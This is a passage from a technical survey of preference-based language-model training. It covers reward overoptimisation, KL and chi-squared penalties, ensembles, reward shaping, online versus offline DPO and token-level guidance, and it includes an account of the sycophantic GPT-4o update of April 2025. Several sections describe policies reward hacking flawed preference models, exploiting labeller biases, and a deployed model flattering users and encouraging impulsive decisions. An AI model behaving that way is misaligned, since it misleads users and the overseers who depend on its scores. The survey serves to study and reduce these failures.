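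Win rates rose and then fell with distance for all three methods. With weak penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter models usually did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. IPO was the least prone to decline, and its largest model showed little or none. The reinforcement-learning curve of 2022 fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-N curve, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning curve, so these results support a rise and fall but don't establish the exact shape of the curve.

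Model size mattered much more here than in the 2022 experiments. The smallest model moved furthest from its base model and began to get worse almost at once. The two findings are compatible because a DPO policy's implicit reward serves as its preference model. A larger policy therefore also means a larger preference model, which helped in 2022 as well.

The training statistics were poor predictors of win rate. For DPO and SLiC, both the accuracy of the implicit reward and the loss had almost no correlation with it. For IPO the correlation was weak, and it vanished among models of the same size. Length explained part of the decline in win rate, since smaller models' implicit rewards followed response length more closely. Correcting for length shifted the trade-off between distance and win rate but did not remove the decline.

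### What a KL penalty secures

From here on, β again means the penalty weight. A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves on average, but it penalises a move towards overrated responses no more than an equally large move towards better ones.

In the 2022 experiments, the penalty worked like early stopping. Runs with different penalties reached the same gold score at the same distance, and a stronger penalty only made them settle sooner. At a given distance, a penalised policy scored higher on the preference model but showed no measurable gain in gold score, so the penalty made the preference model's scores more misleading. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

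The penalty can work very well when the errors in the scores are independent of true reward. A response's score is U = V + X, where V is its true reward and X is the error. The penalised optimum weights each response by exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). If V and X are independent over the base model's responses and the average of exp(X/β) is finite, the error factor cancels from the distribution of true reward. The policy then has exactly the expected true reward that perfect scores would have given at the same β, however large the errors are.

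If the true reward V and the error X are independent standard normal variables, the expected true reward is 1/β and the KL divergence is 1/β², twice what perfect scores would need for the same reward. The expected true reward then equals the distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, so it rises in a straight line and never falls. The decline in the experiments therefore requires errors that depend on the true reward, or errors so extreme that the average of exp(X/β) is infinite.

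### Heavy and light tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study extreme errors in the scores and prove that if the base model's scores have a heavy tail, a policy can reach any average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0.

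The proof takes the responses that score above some high value t and raises their total probability to c/t. This adds about c or more to the average score. If the base model gives those responses a total probability of q, the KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) × log( (c/t)/q ).

With a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence needed for a given increase in the average score tends to zero as t increases. The table shows the KL divergence needed to raise the average score by at least 10 for three distributions of the base model's scores.

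| Score t | Share of the policy's responses | Power law, q = 1/t³ | Exponential, q = e^(−t) | Standard normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 10 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10 | 5 million |

If scores follow a power law, the policy that reaches a given average score with the smallest KL divergence from the base model almost always behaves like the base model and very rarely writes something with an enormous score. If true reward has a light tail, a policy this close to the base model can earn hardly any more true reward than the base model does, so the enormous scores must come from scoring errors. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. With light-tailed scores, by contrast, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in score.

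The theorem proves that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will produce them. In the middle row of the table, the base model writes the responses in question once in a billion samples, so they would probably never come up in training. Kwa and colleagues also say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

They then looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open preference models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked roughly normal for the Pythia model and were ambiguous for Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat also looked normal. Since sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for token sequences that maximised Starling's score.

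The best sequence the search found scored about 2.6 points above Llama's average, but Llama would generate it with a probability of about e^(−1340). A policy that generated it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama and gain only 0.026 in average score. This is a large divergence for a small gain, the opposite of the catastrophic case. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too.

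If the tails are light, the fall in the gold score in 2022 needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think that the errors depended on the true reward, because responses that exploit a preference model may have features that people dislike. They use an example to show how fragile the result for independent errors is. The true reward, V, is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when V lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The score is then right on average at every level of true reward, but the highest scores go to middling responses with large errors. As optimisation increases, the true reward stalls. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but it should be 1, because middling responses with V near 1 can reach a high score with the smallest errors.

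### A stronger charge for rare responses

A different penalty can address the weakness of KL divergence. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) presents χPO, an algorithm that penalises C(π), the policy's average coverage coefficient, during training. This penalty is a form of χ² divergence, and InferenceTimePessimism uses the same penalty in selection.

χPO changes one line of DPO. Where DPO's implicit reward is β log z, with z = π(y)/p(y), χPO uses

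β(z + log z).

Suppose one response scores 7β above another whose probability stays unchanged. To represent that gap in the policy, DPO must multiply the better response's probability by about 1,100, while χPO must multiply it by only about 6. χPO keeps the logarithm because a pure χ² penalty can set some probabilities to exactly zero, and the scores could then no longer be calculated from the policy.

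The guarantee assumes that labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model with true rewards between 0 and R, that the set of policies Π contains the optimum under the combined penalty, and that implicit rewards differ by at most V. With n comparisons and a well-chosen β, χPO has, with probability at least 1 − δ,

regret ≲ V e^(2R) √( C log(|Π|/δ) / n ),

where C is the coverage coefficient of the good policy used for comparison. The base model need not cover any other policy well. For DPO, the corresponding bounds depend on the worst-covered policy in Π, since training might be drawn towards that one. The factor e^(2R) makes the bound loose, at about 22,000 for R = 5, and Huang and colleagues say that every analysis based on the Bradley-Terry model has such a factor. The best β also depends on C, which is unknown. A choice that ignores C still works, but the regret then grows with C instead of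 √C.

They illustrate the difference with an example in which the base model produces a safe response, with a true reward of 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses each have base probability 1/(2n). One has a true reward of 1, and the other, like all remaining responses, has a reward of 0. With n comparisons, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the fitted scores may then favour the worthless one. When they do, the KL-penalised policy with n = 1,000 and β = 0.07 produces that response about half the time. Even at its best β, this policy loses about 0.03 in reward compared with always giving the safe response, while the χPO policy loses about 0.003.

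The χ² penalty also blocks the heavy-tail construction in most cases. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a policy can raise the average score by at most the standard deviation of the base model's scores times √(C(π) − 1). If that standard deviation is finite, as it is for the power law in the table, a policy with C(π) close to 1 can therefore raise the average score only slightly. Under that power law, a policy that scores above 1,000 on 1% of its responses needs a KL divergence of only 0.15, but a C(π) of about 100,000.

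Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on Reddit summaries, using a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters and GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives win rates against a fixed baseline, averaged over three runs.

| Penalty weight β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
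| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO is far more forgiving of a bad setting, but at the usual setting of β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference is within the noise. Comparing the methods at equal β also favours χPO, because it charges for the χ² divergence on top of the KL divergence. A developer who tunes DPO well and stops in time may gain little. χPO still declines with long training at β = 0.05, and the experiment used a model of the size that deteriorated fastest in the earlier DPO study.

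### Stopping, averaging and reshaping

Early stopping needs no change to the training method. According to the 2022 curves, stopping at half the peak distance keeps 75% of the best gain with best-of-N and 85% with reinforcement learning, while going to twice the peak distance keeps 0% with best-of-N and 61% with reinforcement learning. Stopping too soon is therefore better than stopping too late when the peak is uncertain. As when choosing N, the developer needs judgements from outside the preference model, often enough to catch an early peak. In the χPO experiment, DPO at β = 0.05 peaked after about half a pass through the data, so a single test at the end would have missed its best policy.

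An ensemble scores each response with several preference models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-model design with 25% of the labels flipped. They used either the lowest score in the ensemble or the average score minus a penalty for disagreement between the models. Under best-of-N, both methods almost eliminated overoptimisation and improved the final result by up to 70%. Under PPO, they reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without reducing performance.

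Ensembles help only with errors that their members don't share. If half of each model's error variance is common to all of them, averaging five models removes only 40% of the variance, and no number of models can remove more than 50%. Taking the lowest score doesn't help either when every member overrates long answers. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles worked better when their members were pre-trained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even with separate pre-training, optimising against the ensemble still produced flawed outputs that all the members overrated.

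Developers can also reshape the scores. Bounding them rules out the catastrophic case, since no response can have an enormous score, but a rare flaw can still dominate with a score gap of only a few multiples of β. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) subtract the score of a reference response from each response's score and pass the difference through a sigmoid. The result is the preference model's estimate of the probability that the new response would beat the reference.

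The sigmoid compresses differences among high scores. Suppose a sound response scores 3 points above the reference and a flawed one scores 10 points above it. With raw scores and β = 0.1, the optimal policy under the penalty multiplies the flawed response's probability relative to the sound one's by e⁷⁰. After the sigmoid, the scores are 0.953 and 0.99995, and the factor is only 1.6. With this method, Fu and colleagues report win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, at least 5 percentage points above those of competing methods, and no reward hacking after two passes through the data.

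But the sigmoid also hides real differences in quality. An excellent response 5 points above the reference gets only 0.04 more than a good one 3 points above it. This conflicts with the advice from *Chasing the Tail* to rank the best responses correctly, at least when the highest scores are trustworthy. Kwa and colleagues add that bounding the reward can misstate the goal. Bounded rewards would give a trading agent no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming a ruinous one.

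### Preference models that diverge only in training

Two preference models can look equally good under best-of-N even when a trained policy can exploit one much more easily than the other. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* with preference models that treat disagreement among labellers differently.

One Bradley-Terry model learned from the share of labellers who preferred each response, and another only from the majority's choice. A Gaussian model gave each response an average score r and a standard deviation s, which represented disagreement about the response. Comparisons alone cannot determine the scale of r and s, because doubling both leaves every predicted preference unchanged.

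Fang and colleagues fix the scale by giving each response two extra labels, called anchors, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high threshold. For example, if the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response has an 84% chance of exceeding the first and a 50% chance of exceeding the second, then r and s must both be 1. The labels came from Skywork, an existing preference model, or from DeepSeek language models acting as judges.

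The preference models had 3 billion parameters, and the policy was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. UltraRM, a separate preference model with 13 billion parameters, provided the gold scores on 500 held-out prompts. Under best-of-N, the two Bradley-Terry models and the plain Gaussian model performed about equally well. Under PPO, gold scores soon fell with the majority-vote model and the plain Gaussian model, a decline Fang and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. The anchored models did best under best-of-N and remained stable under PPO.

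Benchmark accuracy would not have reliably predicted the rapid decline. Of the three models, only the Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares avoided it, but that model scored lowest on RewardBench, with 71.7% against 73.2% for the Gaussian model and 75.9% for the majority-vote model. On another benchmark, PPE-P, the order was reversed, with the Bradley-Terry model at 59.3%, the Gaussian model at 57.7% and the majority-vote model at 57.1%.

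The size of the score gaps, which affects PPO but not best-of-N, may explain part of the result. Training on majority verdicts produced wider gaps than training on vote shares, and wider gaps have the same effect as a lower β. The plain Gaussian model's scale is arbitrary, so a given β could mean a strong or weak penalty. Comparing the policies at equal KL divergence would help separate this effect from differences in the quality of the scores. The anchored models also used a strong preference model or language model, so their advantage may come partly from better information.

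Anchors also make it possible to use the standard deviation to rank responses more cautiously. Fang and colleagues ranked responses in best-of-N by a chosen quantile of the predicted distribution instead of its average. Lower quantiles, which penalise responses that labellers would probably disagree about, gave better gold scores.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened.

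According to this account, OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included changes involving memory and fresher data, and each of the changes had looked beneficial on its own. User ratings are often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

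OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and in A/B tests the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and it released the update based on the positive evaluations and A/B tests.

The A/B tests were a poor check because they measured nearly the same thing as the new reward signal. Users who give flattery a thumbs-up will probably also prefer a flattering model in a test. In the gold-model experiments, the fall is visible only because the policy is not optimised against the gold score. The expert testers, the nearest equivalent here, were the ones who noticed something wrong.

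OpenAI published no measurements of quality during training, so we can't tell where the model was on the curve of quality against optimisation. Several things also changed at once, so the choice of rewards may be more to blame than the amount of optimisation. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and would block a launch over concerns about behaviour even when A/B tests looked good.

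## Does the training need fresh samples and fresh labels?

Labellers compare responses from an earlier policy, and optimisation then makes the new policy's responses less like those. Some developers train only on the original pairs, as in DPO. Others sample fresh responses from the policy as it changes and score them with the existing preference model, as in PPO. A few also ask labellers to compare the fresh responses, then update the preference model with the results.

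Scoring fresh responses with a fixed preference model adds no information about what people want, because every score derives from the old comparisons. Correcting the preference model requires fresh labels. Fresh responses do show what the policy now writes, so training can lower the probability of a low-scoring response that was missing from the data and apply the KL penalty to the policy's actual output.

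Papers use the word "online" for two different practices. Online DPO applies the DPO loss to pairs sampled from the current policy, but some papers label these pairs with a fixed preference model and others with the true preferences.

### What a fixed set of pairs leaves open

Suppose the base model writes response A with probability 0.09, B with 0.90 and C with 0.01. C is very bad, but it doesn't appear in any recorded pair. Labellers prefer A to B 95% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of about 3. With β set to 1, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the policy's probabilities for A and B, and it is lowest when A is about twice as likely as B. Probabilities of 0.66, 0.33 and 0.01 for A, B and C minimise the loss, but so do 0.067, 0.033 and 0.90, so a policy that writes C 90% of the time can have the same loss as one that writes it 1% of the time.

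Training can raise C's probability without any evidence in C's favour. In a tabular policy, with one adjustable number per response, each DPO step raises A's number and lowers B's by the same amount. B starts with ten times A's probability, so lowering it frees more probability than A takes up, and C gets a share of the rest. By the time the loss reaches its minimum, C has risen from 1% to 1.6%. The rise could be larger in a neural network, because each update changes the probabilities of many responses at once and the loss does not limit C's probability.

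Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty limits how often the policy writes C. A policy that writes C 90% of the time has a KL divergence of 3.9 from the base model. The optimal policy under the penalty would write C that often only if the preference model scored C at 7.8, compared with 3 for A and 0 for B.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove theorems that formalise this difference. Their counterexample makes an assumption favourable to DPO, that the implicit rewards themselves, and not just the differences between them, nearly match the true rewards on everything the base model writes. There are three possible responses, A, B and C, and the base model never writes C. If the implicit rewards of A and B are both 0.1 too low and β is 0.1, the policy's probabilities for A and B add up to e⁻¹, or 0.37. The remaining 63% goes to C, so the KL divergence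 from the base model is infinite.

They conclude that DPO needs the base model, which supplies the responses in their analysis, to cover everything that any policy might write. Let ε be the mean squared error of the scores or implicit rewards on the base model's responses. Up to constant factors, the bounds on regret are

DPO: regret ≲ C_all × √ε

reinforcement learning: regret ≲ C_near × √ε.

C_all is the largest ratio of a response's probability under any policy to its probability under the base model. C_near is the largest such ratio among policies whose KL divergence from the base model is at most 2R/β, where R is the largest absolute score.

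The separation relies on that limit, R, on the scores. Song and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning would fail on the same example if the preference model could give C an unlimited score. Developers can easily clip scores, but a policy's log-ratios have no equally natural limit. Policies that count as near the base model may also differ from it considerably. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL limit is 20, which allows a policy to always give a response that the base model writes about once in 500 million samples.

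Preference data that covers the relevant features can be enough, even if many responses are missing from it. In a simulation, Song and colleagues described 100 responses by 16 shared features and generated comparisons among only 50 of them. Both DPO and reinforcement learning raised the probability of the best response, which was not among the 50. They then repeated the test with 500 unrelated responses, half of which were missing from the data. DPO raised the average probability of the missing responses, even though the data gave no information about whether they were good.

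Song and colleagues also tested how much fresh samples help without fresh labels. Their method, HyPO, adds a KL penalty, computed on fresh samples from the policy, to the DPO loss on the recorded pairs. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. With 1.4 billion parameters, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO, so better control of the KL divergence explains only part of the advantage of reinforcement learning. They suggest that a separate preference model may also generalise better.

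### Coverage and the shape of the loss

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, derive one bound for a family of offline methods that includes DPO and IPO. They compare the trained policy π with π*, the policy that minimises the loss on every pair. Let ε be the amount by which π's expected loss exceeds the minimum, and let C measure how well the data cover π*. The curvature c describes how sharply the loss rises on either side of its minimum, and R limits the size of the log-ratios. Then

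KL(π* ‖ π) ≤ √(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + (e^R/2) × Cε/c.

Curvature matters because a small excess loss implies nearly correct log-ratios only if the loss rises quickly when they are wrong. DPO's logistic loss flattens as the gap between two responses' log-ratios widens. With β = 1, its second derivative is 0.25 at a gap of zero but only 0.007 at a gap of 5. IPO's squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, and it outperformed DPO in a summarisation experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. They also found that leaving the base model's probabilities out of the loss made the policy slightly but consistently worse.

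Here the data need to cover only one good policy, which seems to contradict Song and colleagues, but the assumptions differ. Agarwal and colleagues assume that no policy gives any response a log-probability below −R/4, which rules out a base model that never writes C. With this assumption, the bound contains a factor of e^R. If a response has 100 tokens, each with probability 0.1, R must be at least 920, and the last term of the bound is then useless unless the excess loss is practically zero.

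### When a model cannot represent the truth

Even with unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, the choice of method can matter if a network is too limited. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare DPO with two-stage training, which fits a preference model and then optimises a policy against it. They judge both methods by the penalised true reward.

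| What the networks can represent | Comparison |
|---|---|
| The true reward and the best policy | Equally good |
| The true reward but not the best policy | Two-stage training is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| The best policy but not the true reward | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| Neither, but both networks can express the same scores | Equally good, though online DPO can beat both |
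| Neither, and one network can express more scores than the other | Either can win |

DPO can do worse than two-stage training when the policy network can't tell some responses apart. Suppose the base model writes A, B and C equally often, their true rewards are 5, 0 and −2, and β is 1. If the network can't distinguish A from C, it has to raise or lower their probabilities together. Their average reward is 1.5, so reinforcement learning with the true rewards raises both by a factor of e^1.5, or 4.5, relative to B. DPO instead fits the probability that each response beats B, which is 99% for A and 12% for C. The best single prediction for both is 56%, so DPO raises them by a factor of only 1.25 relative to B. Its expected true reward is 1.07, compared with 1.35 for two-stage training.

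Online DPO doesn't always close this gap, even when it gets true preferences on pairs chosen to make its objective resemble the penalised reward. A weak preference model causes the opposite problem, because two-stage training then loses information before it starts training the policy. Shi and colleagues point out that the preference model can be much smaller than the policy, citing a 2022 system with a 6-billion-parameter preference model and a 175-billion-parameter policy.

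When comparisons are limited, two-stage training can do better than DPO even if both networks can represent the truth. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the true reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least of order d/n, while a preference model that exploits the sparsity has an error of at most order √(k log d / n). For d = 10,000, k = 10 and n = 100,000, these bounds are 0.1 and 0.03, ignoring constants. Beyond about 1.1 million comparisons, d/n is smaller, so the bounds no longer prove an advantage for two-stage training.

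### Why a detour through a preference model can help

Two-stage training usually works better in practice than training the policy directly on the comparisons. This is puzzling when the preference model and the policy are networks of the same size and design, as they often are. The preference model is a function of the comparisons, so by the data processing inequality it cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do. Sampling from the policy adds no such information either. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two methods produce the same policies if both networks can express the same scores and optimisation is exact.

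*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* found a different result in experiments with Reddit summaries and Pythia models. All runs used the DPO loss and the same training settings, to isolate the effect of fresh samples. Online DPO sampled 25 summaries per prompt, scored them with a preference model fitted to the original comparisons, and paired the highest-scoring summary with the lowest-scoring one. A later version of the paper reports the following win rates against human-written summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge.

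| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, fine-tuned on examples | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO from the base model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO from the base model took as many training steps as ordinary DPO and used the same human comparisons, but its win rate was about 6 points higher at both sizes. It required generating and scoring 25 summaries for every prompt. Reward variance cannot explain the gain directly, because the policy was trained only on which summary scored higher, not by how much.

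Swamy and colleagues tested other explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly changed the win rate, which suggests that extra samples don't help simply by making optimisation easier. A round of online DPO still improved the DPO policy when all the training pairs came from the base model, so the gain doesn't seem to arise because preference models benefit more than policies do from varied data. They did find that a separate preference model classified held-out pairs better than a policy's implicit reward did, although both networks started from the same model and learned from the same pairs.

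Their answer is that judging can be simpler to learn than generating. Judging a route through a maze only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires choosing the right direction at every junction. Similarly, a preference model scores a finished text, while a policy's probability for each token has to reflect everything that could follow it. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so a set of comparisons may be large enough to learn a good judge but too small to learn a good policy directly. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are optimal for some simple judge.

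In support of this, Swamy and colleagues found that preference models much smaller than the policy picked summaries by best-of-N nearly as well as models of the policy's own size. They then tested two tasks on which their explanation predicts little or no advantage for online DPO. The first was writing two-word summaries, where generating is hardly more complex than judging. DPO raised the win rate from 6.3% to 21.9%, and a further round of online DPO raised it only to 23.2%. The second task used ROUGE-L, a score that measures word overlap, to compare each summary with a human-written one that the models never saw. To judge this exactly, a model would have to know the hidden summary, and could then write it itself. Online DPO scored 0.352, against 0.354 for the DPO policy it started from.

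The word-overlap result may instead have arisen because a preference model that never sees the hidden summaries learns to predict the overlap poorly. Such a model would bring no gain, whether judging or generating was simpler. Swamy and colleagues' explanation fits all their results, but they didn't measure the complexity of judging and generating directly, and the explanation still needs testing on tasks other than summarisation.

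If it is right, the advantage should also disappear once there are enough comparisons to determine the policy everywhere. In their experiments, the gap between online and offline DPO stayed roughly constant as they varied the amount of data, so the full summarisation dataset is probably far too small to reach that point. They expect larger advantages on tasks that require long-range planning, such as extended conversations.

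### When fresh samples help most

Before this, researchers had disagreed about whether offline training was good enough. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared methods on simple bandit problems, synthetic language tasks and two public preference datasets, and found that on-policy sampling helped most when the base model rarely wrote the best responses. When the base model already favoured good responses, supervised training on a fixed dataset could work well.

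Tajwar and colleagues also separated two features of training: on-policy sampling and actively lowering the probability of bad responses. PPO does both. DPO lowers the probability of the losing response but doesn't sample from the policy, and fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone does neither. The two features had complementary benefits. This may help explain why applying the DPO loss to fresh samples worked so well for Swamy and colleagues.

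### Labelling what the policy now writes

Fresh labels can expose a preference model's mistakes because optimisation makes those mistakes common. In the earlier example of a rare flaw, the base model wrote a flawed response 0.1% of the time, and the KL-penalised optimum did so 52% of the time. About half the pairs sampled from that optimum contain exactly one flawed response, so 100 fresh comparisons would include about 50 useful ones. Getting as many from base-model samples would take about 25,000 comparisons.

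Labelling during training can also help in theory. Shi and colleagues show that when neither network can represent the truth, online DPO with true preferences can beat both DPO and two-stage training. Two-stage training fits the preference model to the base model's responses, including many that the final policy never writes. Online DPO can use the network's limited capacity on the responses that the current policy writes.

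However, a preference model refreshed in this way can become too specialised. In McKinney and colleagues' simulated robot experiments, the reward function learned alongside one policy was often a poor guide for a new policy trained from scratch. A developer who plans to reuse the preference model should therefore keep comparisons from earlier policies in its training data.

Human comparisons in every round are expensive, so some systems take fresh judgements from a program instead. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, train a policy and a generative judge together on tasks with checkable outcomes, such as operating a computer. After each attempt, a program reports success (+1) or failure (−1). The judge votes +1 or −1 on every step, usually three times. The policy's reward for a step is

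outcome + average of the judge's votes,

and the judge's reward for each vote is this sum multiplied by the vote. If an attempt succeeds and the votes on one step are +1, +1 and −1, the policy's reward for that step is 1.33. Each positive vote then earns 1.33 and the negative vote earns −1.33.

The average vote lies between −1 and 1, so the judge can never reverse the sign of the outcome. If all three votes on a step in a successful attempt are −1, the outcome and the average vote sum to zero, and every vote receives zero reward. The judge therefore learns to predict success and failure, and the new information comes from the program.

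The table gives the percentage of tasks the policy completed. For the last column, a language model also rewrote tasks that were too easy or too hard for the policy.

| Task | Before training | Fixed judge | Judge trained too | Judge trained and tasks adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use (OSWorld) | 40.4 | 48.3 | 49.6 | 52.1 |
| Text-based game (AlfWorld) | 39.0 | 51.1 | 55.6 | 60.2 |
| Coding (LiveBench) | 31.3 | 38.8 | 40.0 | 43.2 |
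| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 26.9 | 31.4 | 31.7 | 34.1 |
| Coding (CodeContests) | 21.2 | 25.8 | 26.5 | 27.3 |

Training the judge helped on every benchmark, but by only 0.3 to 4.5 points, much less than the gain from training the policy with a fixed judge. On OSWorld, the gain of 1.3 points amounts to three of the 230 test tasks. In the coding experiments, where the judge wrote unit tests, training it raised the share of correct tests on LiveBench from 27.8% to 73.3%, but raised the policy's score by only 1.2 points.

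Judging each step takes a lot of computation even when the judge stays fixed. For computer use, each training step involved 12 tasks, eight attempts per task, up to 30 actions per attempt and three votes per action, for a total of up to 8,640 votes. Training the judge also means updating a second model. Wang and colleagues report that the trained judge's step-by-step signals worked better than outcomes from checks that people had written. But the judge had learned from such outcomes, so this doesn't show that it could be trained without them. Open-ended requests have no such check, and a judge trained only to agree with its own earlier votes would have nothing to correct its mistakes.

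### Labels that repeat the labeller's mistakes

A fresh label records what the labeller prefers, which may differ from the true reward. More labels average out random errors but not a consistent bias, so they can make the preference model more likely to learn the wrong ranking. Suppose labellers choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one 60% of the time. With 11 independent labels, the majority picks the wrong answer with probability 75%, and with 101 labels the probability is 98%.

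On-policy labelling can make this worse. Fresh comparisons soon remove a flaw that labellers recognise, but if labellers like the flaw, the comparisons confirm its high score and the next round of training makes it more common. User ratings that favour agreeable answers, as in the GPT-4o update, could have this effect. AI labellers are cheaper but have their own biases, and a policy trained and tested with the same AI labeller can score well by exploiting those biases.

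More labels also don't help a Bradley-Terry model when people's disagreements make their pooled preferences cyclic. Swamy and colleagues suggest models that compare two responses directly instead of scoring each one. Such a model could represent the cycle, but the developer would still have to decide whose preferences the policy should follow.

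## How can guidance act on each token, and can a trained policy supply it?

A developer can use a guide to adjust the probability of each token as the base model writes. This requires only one response per prompt, whereas best-of-N generates several and applies the preference model only after they are finished. Unlike reinforcement learning, it also leaves the base model's parameters unchanged, so a small guide can steer a model that would be too expensive to fine-tune. However, the guide has to act on unfinished responses, even though preferences concern finished ones.

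### The exact rule

The KL-penalised optimum q multiplies the base probability of each complete response by exp(r/β) and rescales. Its probability of starting with some text s is the sum over all responses that start with s. If the base model starts with s with probability p(s), then

q(s) = p(s) × E[exp(r/β) | s] / Z,

where the expectation is over the ways in which the base model might continue s. Now define the value of s as

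V(s) = β log E[exp(r/β) | s].

The optimum's probability of s is then p(s) exp(V(s)/β)/Z. Dividing the probability of s followed by token t by the probability of s alone gives

q(t | s) = p(t | s) × exp( (V(s followed by t) − V(s)) / β ).

V(s) is the same for every candidate token, so sampling from the optimum means multiplying each token's base probability by exp(V/β), with V taken after adding the token, and rescaling. For a complete response, V is the score. For unfinished text, V lies between the average final score and the best possible one, close to the average when β is large and to the best when β is small.

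Suppose β is 1 and there are three possible responses, AC, AD and BC, with scores of 0, 4 and 1. The base model starts with A or B equally often. After A it writes C 90% of the time and D 10%, and after B it always writes C. The average of exp(r) after A is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 54.6, or 6.36, so V(A) is 1.85, while V(B) is 1. The exact rule chooses A first with probability 6.36/(6.36 + 2.72), or 0.70, and after A it writes D 86% of the time. It therefore returns AD, the highest-scoring response, with probability 0.60, compared with 0.05 for the base model.

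The table shows what happens if the guide uses other scores for the first token but correct scores for the second.

| Score for the first token | A | B | Probability of starting with A | Probability of AD | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance at all | – | – | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Exact value V | 1.85 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 2.70 |
| Average final score | 0.4 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1.86 |
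| Zero for all unfinished text | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 2.22 |
| Higher if the text looks finished | −1 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.29 |

The average final score is higher for B, because A usually leads to the worst response. But the exact value is higher for A, because it accounts for guidance at the next token, which will make D likely.

For real text, V is a sum over every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. Sampling a few of them is unreliable when the good ones are rare. Five sampled continuations of A would all miss D with probability 0.59, and the estimate of V(A) would then be 0. Sampling also takes a lot of computation. One continuation for each of ten candidate tokens, at each of 200 positions, adds up to 2,000 continuations for a single answer.

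### Scores for unfinished text

ARGS, a 2024 method by Khanov and colleagues, avoids this work by using an ordinary preference model to score the unfinished text with each candidate token appended, then adding the weighted score to that token's log-probability. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that such scores can be arbitrary. The training loss depends only on the scores of complete responses, so a preference model can reach the lowest possible loss whatever scores it gives partial ones. In the paper's extreme case, the model gives all unfinished text a score of zero, so guidance changes nothing until the last token.

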